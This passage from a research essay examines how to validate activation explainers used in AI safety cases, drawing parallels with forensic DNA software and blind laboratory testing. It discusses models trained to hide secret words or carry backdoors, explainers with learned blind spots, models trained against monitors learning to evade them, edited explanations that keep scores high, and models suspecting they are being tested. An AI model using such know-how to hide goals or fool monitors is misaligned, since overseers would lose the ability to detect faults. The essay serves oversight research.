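Abebe and colleagues concede that a defence could choose only cases where the program is sure to fail. In court, the rules on relevance limit this. Testers of an explainer could set a similar limit by requiring each group they test to represent a way the safety case's claim could be false.

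### Learned blind spots

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon". They then trained activation oracles on different copies, using the same training questions each time. An oracle might be expected to do best on the kind of model it trained on. For copies that had trained only on giving hints about their word, the opposite happened:

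| Source of the oracle's training activations | Hidden word named exactly |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A copy hiding a different word | 71% |
| A copy hiding the same word | 35% |

A probe could still read the word from the oracle's own activations. The blind spot was also specific to that word. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. The oracles were often confident in their wrong answers, so an auditor would have had no warning. The oracle may have learned to disregard the word because it was present throughout training but never helped to answer a training question.

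The experiment covered one small model and five words, and the differences were smaller for copies that refused to discuss their word. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' auditing game, an NLA built from the altered model did reveal the planted fault, so such training doesn't always produce a blind spot.

The result still affects how testers should plant faults. If they alter a copy of the target and run an existing explainer on it, the explainer has never trained on activations that contain the fault, as with the oracle that scored 94 per cent. But a developer that trains an explainer on a finished model may be using activations that already contain a fault, as with the oracle that scored 35 per cent. To measure detection in that situation, testers must plant the fault before training the explainer. Bersia and Gaintseva trained each oracle in about 18 hours on one processor, so this is practical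 for small models but would take far more computation for frontier models.

### Information that explanations leave out

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information in activations is "unverbalizable". Their example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour activated by a particular trigger. A model may be unable to state the trigger even though other techniques can detect it. They call the concern speculative and say it does not appear to have limited their audits so far. That is only mildly reassuring, because auditors who relied on explanations would not know what the explanations left out.

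There is some evidence of such a gap in models' reports about themselves. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used three labels to describe the capabilities a query required. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B got all three labels right for 94 per cent of queries, while the model itself, when asked for the labels, got all three right for 68 per cent. Some of the gap may come from the method, since the probes learned the labels from training data and the model saw only four examples. The model was also classifying queries, not explaining activations.

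Dingeto found a similar gap in an NLA. With RECAP, which trains the target to keep chosen words readable, 80 per cent of the words a probe named were correct, compared with 44 to 63 per cent for the verbalizer at the same recall. Neither a larger reconstructor nor a direct reward for truth closed the gap.

Testers should train a probe for each planted fault. If the probe detects the fault and the explainer does not, the explainer failed to report information that was available. If neither detects it, the activation may not contain information about the fault, and testers should try other layers and tokens. For backdoors, they also need transcripts with and without the trigger, because an auditor will seldom find the trigger by chance.

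### Drift after further training

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, then kept the probes fixed while the models underwent twelve kinds of update. Duan counted a fall of at least 0.05 in a probe's ranking score as a "big drop". Big drops occurred in 1 to 3 per cent of cases after quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it takes fewer resources to run, and in 43 to 54 per cent after fine-tuning.

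Big drops occurred in 30 per cent of cases overall, but in 57 per cent for probes that detect personal information and only 8 per cent for probes that distinguish unsafe requests from harmless ones that resemble them. Duan recommends rechecking probes after any fine-tuning, starting with those most likely to fail. Information available before the update can help predict which those are.

The information was usually still present in a shifted form. In Duan's repair test, realignment, which corrects for the shift without labelled examples, repaired all 111 cases that needed it. Dingeto found that probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps of further training, and restored them in all nine cases by fitting a map between paired activations. Neither study realigned an explainer, which has to read many properties at once. Denamganaï describes a related proposal for a shared explainer with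 a small adapter for each target model.

Verbalizers can still work on a model after at least light fine-tuning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw good transfer between versions of a model but did not study it carefully. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* tested existing verbalizers, unchanged, on altered copies of base models, each with its own secret word. Where the text was identical for every copy of the same base model, the explanations named the copy's own word at 12 to 25 per cent of token positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8 per cent. The verbalizers could not have guessed this difference from the text. However, the copies differed from the originals only by small adapters, so the result may not hold after extensive further training.

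A developer could use two explainers, one retrained on every new version of the target to limit drift and one trained on an earlier version to guard against blind spots. Testers should measure both on the same planted faults.

### Selection by the explainer's reports

An explainer's reports also become weaker evidence when developers use them to decide how to train a model. The audit in the previous section detects 90 per cent of faults. If nobody has used the explainer in training, a clean report from that audit lowers a 10 per cent chance of a fault to 1.1 per cent.

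Now suppose that the developer responds to each alarm by retraining the model until the alarm stops, and that this is as likely to hide a fault as to remove it. The audit misses 10 per cent of faulty models at the start, and half of the other 90 per cent end up with a hidden fault. After the final clean report, the chance of a fault is

0.10 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50) = 5.5 per cent

or five times as high. The even split is only an assumption, but Dingeto's failed attempts to repair an NLA show that training can improve a score without improving what it is meant to measure. Research that Dingeto cites also suggests that models trained against a monitor can learn to evade it.

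Using an explainer to choose among finished models weakens its reports as evidence less than using it during training. If a developer trains ten versions independently and releases one with a clean report, that report is roughly as informative as it would have been for a single model. But running the same explainer again adds little, because it probably misses any remaining fault. Testers should therefore ask how the developer used the explainer, and compare its reports with those of a second explainer that nobody consulted during training or selection.

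### Altered explanations

Reviewers might also receive explanations that someone has edited. Dingeto tested this by replacing true words in explanations with false ones, choosing replacements that kept the reconstruction score high. Choosing them this way removed about 87 per cent of the drop in score that false words would otherwise have caused.

An independent probe could still catch many of the lies, because editing an explanation does not change the activation. The probe ranked true statements above false ones about 95 per cent of the time on the model trained with RECAP, but only 51 per cent of the time on the ordinary model, which is no better than guessing. A probe is therefore a safeguard only for content it has been shown to detect reliably, which rarely includes intentions.

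Reviewers need the explainer's original output, from a log that the people writing the safety case cannot edit. Testers can check this safeguard by inserting altered explanations into the safety case files and counting how many the reviewers catch.

### Disputes over DNA software

All of these tests require access to the explainer and the target's activations. Makers of forensic software have often resisted requests for similar access. New York City's medical examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool in 2010 to interpret DNA samples. According to *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, defence teams could not obtain an expert review for more than five years, during which the program was used in over 1,300 criminal cases. The first review, in 2016, found an undisclosed function that could drop evidence favourable to the defence.

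Clarkson University's *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System* adds that this function contradicted the method the laboratory had described in testimony and peer-reviewed papers. Readers could not have discovered the function from those papers. ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* reports that a judge later made the code public at the news organisation's request.

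*Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case* (Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic, 2021) describes a 2021 New Jersey appeals court ruling that let an independent expert examine the code of another DNA program, TrueAllele, before the hearing on whether to admit its results. In its opinion, published by New Jersey Courts, the court wrote that intellectual property law "was never meant to justify concealing relevant information" from parties to a prosecution. It also cited an earlier case in which outside experts found significant errors in a breathalyser's code.

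Abebe and colleagues point out that reading code can expose programming mistakes but reveals little about error rates, so the defence also has to run the program on inputs it has chosen. Published validation studies may not be an adequate substitute for this testing. The chief executive of the company that makes TrueAllele co-authored seven of the eight studies of it that they discuss, and he is thanked for his guidance in the eighth.

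Running the system matters even more for an explainer, because nobody can find its blind spots by reading its weights. But testers should also read the ordinary code around it. For example, a filter that discards garbled explanations before the grader sees them could remove the only ones that mention a fault. If the safety case did not disclose the filter, reviewers would be in much the same position as defendants were with the New York program.

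### Blind tests in ordinary casework

Even with full access, a test can overstate accuracy if the people taking it know they are being tested. A national study of forensic laboratories in 1977 found that both false positives and false negatives were more common on disguised samples than on declared ones. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how Houston's laboratory disguises its tests. A quality division, separate from the sections that analyse evidence, creates cases with invented names and sends them through the police property room. From 2015 to 2018 it submitted 973 samples. Analysts completed 901 and recognised only 51 as tests.

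Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, report on 51 test cases disguised as real firearms casework. Examiners made no false identifications or eliminations, but they answered "inconclusive" in 74 per cent of comparisons between items from different guns and 31 per cent of comparisons between items from the same gun. The laboratory accepted these answers as satisfactory, partly because it had deliberately included poor-quality items. Blind testing prevents examiners from taking special care with test cases, but testers must still decide how to count vague answers.

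The people or agents using an explainer in an audit need to be blind to whether the model has a fault. If they know that it does, they can read more tokens, try another layer or keep generating explanations until something suspicious appears. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instructed their auditing agent to find the root cause of the model's misalignment, so it knew the model was misaligned. The result shows that the NLA can help an agent search for a problem it knows exists, but not how often the same agent would have reported a fault in a sound model.

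### A test plan

Adversarial testing should start with a team that did not build the explainer and has an incentive to find its failures. The team fine-tunes copies of the target model, planting faults in some and giving others a similar amount of harmless training. Without the harmlessly trained copies, auditors might learn to recognise fine-tuning instead of faults.

The auditors receive the copies among their ordinary work and do not know which are tests or how many have faults. They follow the written procedure they would use in a real audit, including its rule for raising an alarm. The testers keep the answers secret until the auditors have submitted all their reports.

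The planted faults should cover the weaknesses that experiments have already exposed:

| What testers vary | Weakness it can expose |
|---|---|
| Whether they plant the fault before or after training the explainer | Learned blind spots |
| Whether the fault is a word, a goal or a backdoor, with a probe to check that the activation contains it | Information the explainer does not put into words |
| How much further training the target receives after the explainer is finished | Drift |
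| Whether developers used the explainer's reports to train or choose the model | Selection |

Testers should publish the detection rate and the false-alarm rate for every group as well as the average. The worst group's result will partly reflect bad luck. If an explainer has a true detection rate of 90 per cent in each of ten groups, and each group contains 20 independent faults, there is a 76 per cent chance that at least one group will show a detection rate of 80 per cent or less.

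Testers should therefore retest the worst group on new cases before concluding that the weakness is real. If the group's detection rate stays at 50 per cent while the average is 86 per cent, a safety case that cannot rule out that kind of fault should use 50 per cent in its calculations.

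## How strict should the standard be, and who should apply it?

Developers already use explainers that have not passed tests like these, and reviewers have to decide what to do with their reports. They could refuse to consider the reports, consider them all but give them less weight, or combine several imperfect methods. Under any of these policies, reviewers may accept a faulty model because of a falsely reassuring report, or hold back a sound one because of a false alarm.

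### Keeping unvalidated reports out

The best argument for a gate is that readers find it hard to discount fluent text. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that training on human feedback can make a model's wrong answers to complex questions more convincing to human evaluators. AI readers can have similar trouble. In the CHIVE test of causal claims, Gemini 3.1 Pro's judgements became much worse when it could consult an NLA. That should not have happened if it had given the explanations only the weight they deserved.

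Early acceptance is also hard to reverse. American courts kept admitting bite-mark evidence for decades after a ruling accepted it without any accuracy figures. Similarly, a developer that had released three models partly because of an explainer's reports would have a reason not to look for faults in the explainer, since finding one would cast doubt on all three releases.

Konrad and colleagues propose a strict gate for AI systems in fields such as medicine and credit. They would authorise a system only for a specific use, and only if six safeguards are in place: a defined domain, independent checks on the output, monitoring after release, a named party who is responsible, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing the system. Each safeguard scores 1 if it is present and documented and 0 if it is not, and the lowest score decides the result:

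VC = min(v₁, v₂, …, v₆)

A system with no withdrawal procedure would score 0.83 on a simple average but scores 0 under this rule. The rule would suit explainers too, because a low false-alarm rate cannot make up for an unknown miss rate.

Konrad and colleagues object to making interpretability the test a system must pass. They cite a clinical study that found a 53-point gap between how well researchers could detect hazards in a model's internal representations and how well its output reflected them. So evidence about what a model represents doesn't establish how it will behave. They would weigh such evidence alongside behavioural tests, independent review, and input from experts and affected people.

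A gate protects reviewers from false reassurance if the validation behind it is sound, but it also keeps out true warnings. The explanations of the Russian replies came from an NLA with no measured miss rate, and auditors would have lost a useful clue if they had refused to read them. Applying the gate only to reassuring reports would avoid this loss, but reviewers would then need another safeguard against false alarms.

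### Weighing everything

The case for admitting every report is that even a weak warning can change the right decision. Suppose that reviewers see a 5 per cent chance of a fault. Releasing a faulty model would cost 30 units, and an investigation that costs 1 unit would find the fault half the time. The expected benefit of investigating is

0.05 × 0.5 × 30 = 0.75

which is less than the cost. An unvalidated explainer then raises an alarm that the reviewers consider only twice as likely from a faulty model as from a sound one. The chance of a fault rises to about 9.5 per cent, and the benefit to

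0.095 × 0.5 × 30 ≈ 1.4

so they should now investigate. A gate would have hidden the alarm from them.

The weakness of this approach is that the reviewers had to guess the factor of two. If they guess too high after an alarm, they waste an investigation. The same mistake after a clean report can lead them to release a faulty model, and the error grows as reports accumulate. Weighing reports this way therefore works much better for warnings than for reassurance. Suppose reviewers start with a 10 per cent chance of a fault and treat each of ten clean reports as 1.5 times as likely to come from a sound model as from a faulty one. If the reports were independent, the chance of a fault would fall to 0.2 per cent. If all ten share one blind spot and are worth no more than a single report, it falls only to 6.9 per cent.

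### Combining imperfect methods

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to think that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. The reasoning is that a deceptive model can produce whatever output its developers want to see, but faking its internal processing would be much harder. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has expressed a similar hope that looking inside models might let developers systematically block every jailbreak (a trick that gets a model past its safeguards).

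Nanda now argues, in the 2025 post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, that behavioural tests are being held to a standard that interpretability cannot meet either. Current tools reconstruct a model's activations with errors, and researchers who find no sign of deception cannot be sure they didn't miss it. Nanda suggests that high reliability might mean a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe, and doubts that any current approach will achieve this for systems far more intelligent than people. Interpretability should therefore be one layer of defence among several.

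The other layers could include having a second model read the target's written reasoning, questioning many copies of the target separately to look for inconsistencies, and setting traps that tempt it to misbehave. Some of these rely on what the target says, and developers put far more effort into shaping a commercial chatbot's answers than researchers put into a model organism's. The chatbot's internal processing could therefore reveal more than its words, which is a good reason to include an explainer.

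Combining methods reduces misses but adds false alarms. Suppose that three methods each miss 30 per cent of faults, raise false alarms for 5 per cent of sound models, and make their errors independently. If reviewers act on any alarm, they miss

0.30³ = 2.7 per cent

of faults, but they also act on

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14 per cent

of sound models. If 20 per cent of faults are invisible to all three methods, the combined miss rate can't fall below 20 per cent, however many similar methods they add. Denamganaï's experiment with hints, in which three ways of reading activations all failed to help, suggests that this is a realistic concern. Reviewers should therefore measure the miss rate of the whole combination.

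An explainer also has to contribute more than simpler tools would. In a December talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued for testing methods on measurable tasks with today's models. One example was Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where simple activation steering worked better than more complex methods.

### A standard graded by use

Part of the disagreement disappears if the requirements depend on how auditors use a report. The scheme below combines the three positions and is not a rule that developers, courts or regulators have adopted.

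| Use of the report | What reviewers should require |
|---|---|
| A lead | A record of how the auditors obtained it |
| A finding of a problem | Corroboration by a method that tends to make different mistakes |
| A finding of absence | An upper bound on the miss rate, including for the worst group in adversarial tests |

When auditors use an explanation as a lead, they should record how many explanations they read and what they already suspected. A reference to deception means more if it appeared in one of the first 20 explanations than if auditors found it after reading 20,000. The requirement is light because following up a lead will usually expose an error.

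If an alarm must be corroborated before it counts as a finding of a problem, a developer could avoid the finding by never investigating the alarm. The alarm should therefore stay in the safety case as an unresolved doubt until the developer has investigated it, and reviewers should be able to delay a release because of it.

For a finding of absence, the safety case itself determines how low the miss rate must be. Suppose that reviewers start with a 10 per cent chance of a fault, that the false-alarm rate is 4 per cent, and that the argument requires the chance to be at most 2 per cent after a clean report. The miss rate m must then satisfy

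0.10m / (0.10m + 0.90 × 0.96) ≤ 0.02

which means that m can be at most about 18 per cent. If an explainer detects every one of 16 independent planted faults, its miss rate is probably below that limit. If the argument requires a chance of 0.1 per cent, m can be at most about 0.9 per cent, and the explainer would have to detect 345 faults without a miss. The first target is realistic for a few well-defined faults. The second is close to the kind of reliability that Nanda considers out of reach.

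The scheme doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. It also doesn't resolve the objection that people may be unable to treat a vivid lead as only a lead. Reviewers could reduce that danger by having one group investigate leads and another group, which hasn't read the explanations, judge the findings.

### The validation file

A developer that relies on a finding of absence should have to submit a validation file with it. The table is an example of such a file for one claim about Claude Opus 4.6, "the model did not suspect a test", based on the published evidence on its NLA.

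| Entry | What it should contain | Published evidence for this claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claim type | The exact claim, and what would count against it | The researchers counted references to tests. These may reflect a benchmark's format instead of a belief. |
| Explainer and layer | Versions of the explainer and the target, the layer, the tokens and the flagging rule | Anthropic trained an explainer on an early snapshot and also used it on later ones. |
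| Controls | A reader with only the transcript, swapped activations, neutral questions and cases where the answer is "no" | The researchers used real conversations, steering and rewritten prompts. They concede that a model with the full text would probably do well on their quantitative tests. |
| Error rates | Both rates with their bounds, for each relevant group | The method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary programming transcripts, which suggests a false-alarm rate between 0.5 and 14 per cent. The miss rate is unknown. |
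| Failed readings | Every reading that was vague, garbled or left out | Vague explanations count as clean. On the blackmail test, explanations left out suspicion that the model had put into words. |
| Expiry | Events that end the file's validity, and who must act on them | The explanations still seemed relevant and useful on later snapshots, but this is an impression, not an error rate. |

In their review of Google DeepMind's safety case, Barrett and colleagues explain why expiry matters. Under its policy, Google DeepMind assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, later models will too until the next scheduled test. But the case relies on models lacking certain abilities, and the company is working to improve some of them. The reviewers wanted the case to specify what behaviour would make it invalid. An explainer's file should expire after any change that means its measured error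 rates no longer apply, or when users find a fault that an audit missed.

On this evidence, reviewers should not accept the claim. The most serious gap is the miss rate, which researchers could start to estimate by training copies of the model to treat some meaningless detail, such as a particular date format, as a sign of a test, and to behave differently when they see it without mentioning why. Researchers would then know which transcripts should make the model suspect a test, and an explainer could not guess the answer from the text. But a suspicion planted this way might be easier to detect than one that arose by accident.

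A developer could also argue that the model would have behaved just as well if it had not suspected a test. Behavioural experiments can address this claim more directly. Nanda suggests editing a model's written reasoning so that the model appears to have concluded it is not being evaluated. Anthropic ran an experiment of this kind when it suppressed signals associated with testing, although some of the model's suspicion apparently remained.

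Developers' safety arguments already depend on this issue. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is unlikely, based on the company's alignment assessment. It lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

### What an outside review found

The developer is the obvious choice to compile a validation file because it has the activations, the explainer and the staff who understand them, but it also wants the model to pass. METR's review of another Anthropic argument shows how much an outside reviewer can find even when the developer's conclusion is probably right.

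In its *Risk Report* of February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). Most of its autonomy tests had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Even if everyone chose it, their answers would be compatible with any probability from zero to just under 50%.

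Five employees at first gave a different answer. Anthropic asked them to clarify, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. The survey's title and introduction also made clear that it was meant to help rule a capability in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

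Auditors could make each of these mistakes with an explainer. The broad lowest answer resembles a vague explanation that counts as clean, and the missing response resembles a failed reading that someone leaves out of the total. The selective follow-up is the easiest to overlook. Suppose that an explainer detects 80 per cent of faults, and auditors rerun it only on the transcripts it has flagged and accept the second result. If the two runs are independent, the detection rate falls to

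0.80 × 0.80 = 64 per cent

even though the auditors may believe that they are only being careful.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but thought the evidence in the report was inadequate to establish it. METR relied instead on its own evaluations and on the fact that the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it was automating any risky field of research. Evidence from public use is available only after release, so a reviewer who had to decide beforehand would have needed a better survey or other tests.

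Readers of the public report could not have done the same review, because METR also saw the survey questions, some results of Anthropic's internal monitoring and a document with further evidence. It saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto publication but did neither, and METR hopes to limit such powers to redaction in future. In response to the review, Anthropic planned to correct its account of the survey.

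### Confidentiality and speed

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company keeps some information about its safety work confidential because it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing resources and training, because it is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's answer is to give outside evaluators deep access and let them publish their evidence and conclusions. In October 2026, it began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

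METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the benefits and limits of such access. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe which important evidence was missing. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, although they cannot check that evidence themselves.

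Access also helps evaluators find differences between a company's private and public statements. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version added that the speedup might plausibly have exceeded that factor (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). After seeing the private version, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought that the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

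Some reviews have been less thorough. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight" because it relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. A review like this could check the reasoning in a validation file, but not whether the explainer works.

Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold a model's weights and activations, and perhaps the test cases, since developers might train on them. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the number of faults an explainer missed. In their review of Google DeepMind's case, Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers who hold back evidence state that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. Evaluators can also protect confidential information they receive. METR (2026) uses six levels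 of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved have information about an unreleased model, and they discuss it under a code name.

Time is harder to find because developers are under intense commercial pressure to release models, and a delay may give the advantage to a competitor that tests less. For its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, METR (2026) had access to the model for 10 business days and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. By contrast, one round of the Google DeepMind review took about four person-months. Outside evaluators could save time by validating an explainer on earlier versions of the target while the new model is still in training. Just before release, they would only have to check whether the measured error rates still hold.

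### Evaluators and public bodies

Anthropic states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. But an evaluator that works by invitation still depends on the developer for access and for permission to publish. A public body with legal powers could demand both. It could also test every developer's explainers on a secret collection of model organisms, which no company could credibly do for itself.

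The main argument against giving a public body this role now is that it would have little settled science to apply. Cotra worries that talk of auditing and verification is premature when there is no agreed way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra also argues that standards cannot develop while the public has to rely on opaque judgement. That is a reason to require publication of error rates and failed readings even before anyone can say what the limits should be.

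Other bodies may have the power to request a review but not use it. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not.

The developer could reasonably compile the file, while outside evaluators run the blind tests and a public body sets the minimum contents and guarantees access. Konrad and colleagues add that reviewers who disagree should publish named minority reports instead of averaging their views. This would be particularly useful for claims about beliefs, where specialists disagree about what the tests measure.

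### Do the decision-makers understand the evidence?

Good evidence is of little use if the executive who approves a release misreads it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that a written safety case used to be fair evidence that its writers understood the system. They think it is becoming weaker evidence, because faster development leaves less time for scrutiny and AI can produce coherent documents that nobody has properly understood.

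Under one proposal, each decision-maker would submit a Personal Understanding Statement, a short safety case for the claim that they understand enough to decide. The statement covers the decision, how they have framed it, the system in its setting and the argument for safety. For each of these, they have to show that they can explain it, reason about it, predict what would happen in new circumstances, challenge it and revise their view. They also have to list what they do not understand and say whether it matters.

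An executive who plans to rely on an explainer could be asked what its reports would look like if the model did suspect a test, and which result would have led the executive to stop the release. If the miss rate is high, the correct answer to the first question is that the reports might look the same as they do now. An executive who can't answer either question is relying on the reports because they read well.

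The proposal also requires decision-makers to identify simplifications and justify them as true enough for the decision. "The model believes this is a test" may be one. Even if Šekrst and Geld are right that the underlying state is not a belief, the phrase could be good enough for a release decision if the state reliably predicts when the model will behave differently. It would not be good enough if the state reflected only a benchmark's layout and had no effect on behaviour.

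Barrett and colleagues tried their method on two scenarios, one of which involved a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They devised tests of understanding, but no one has taken them yet, so it is unknown whether the tests can distinguish an executive who understands the evidence from one who has only rehearsed the answers.
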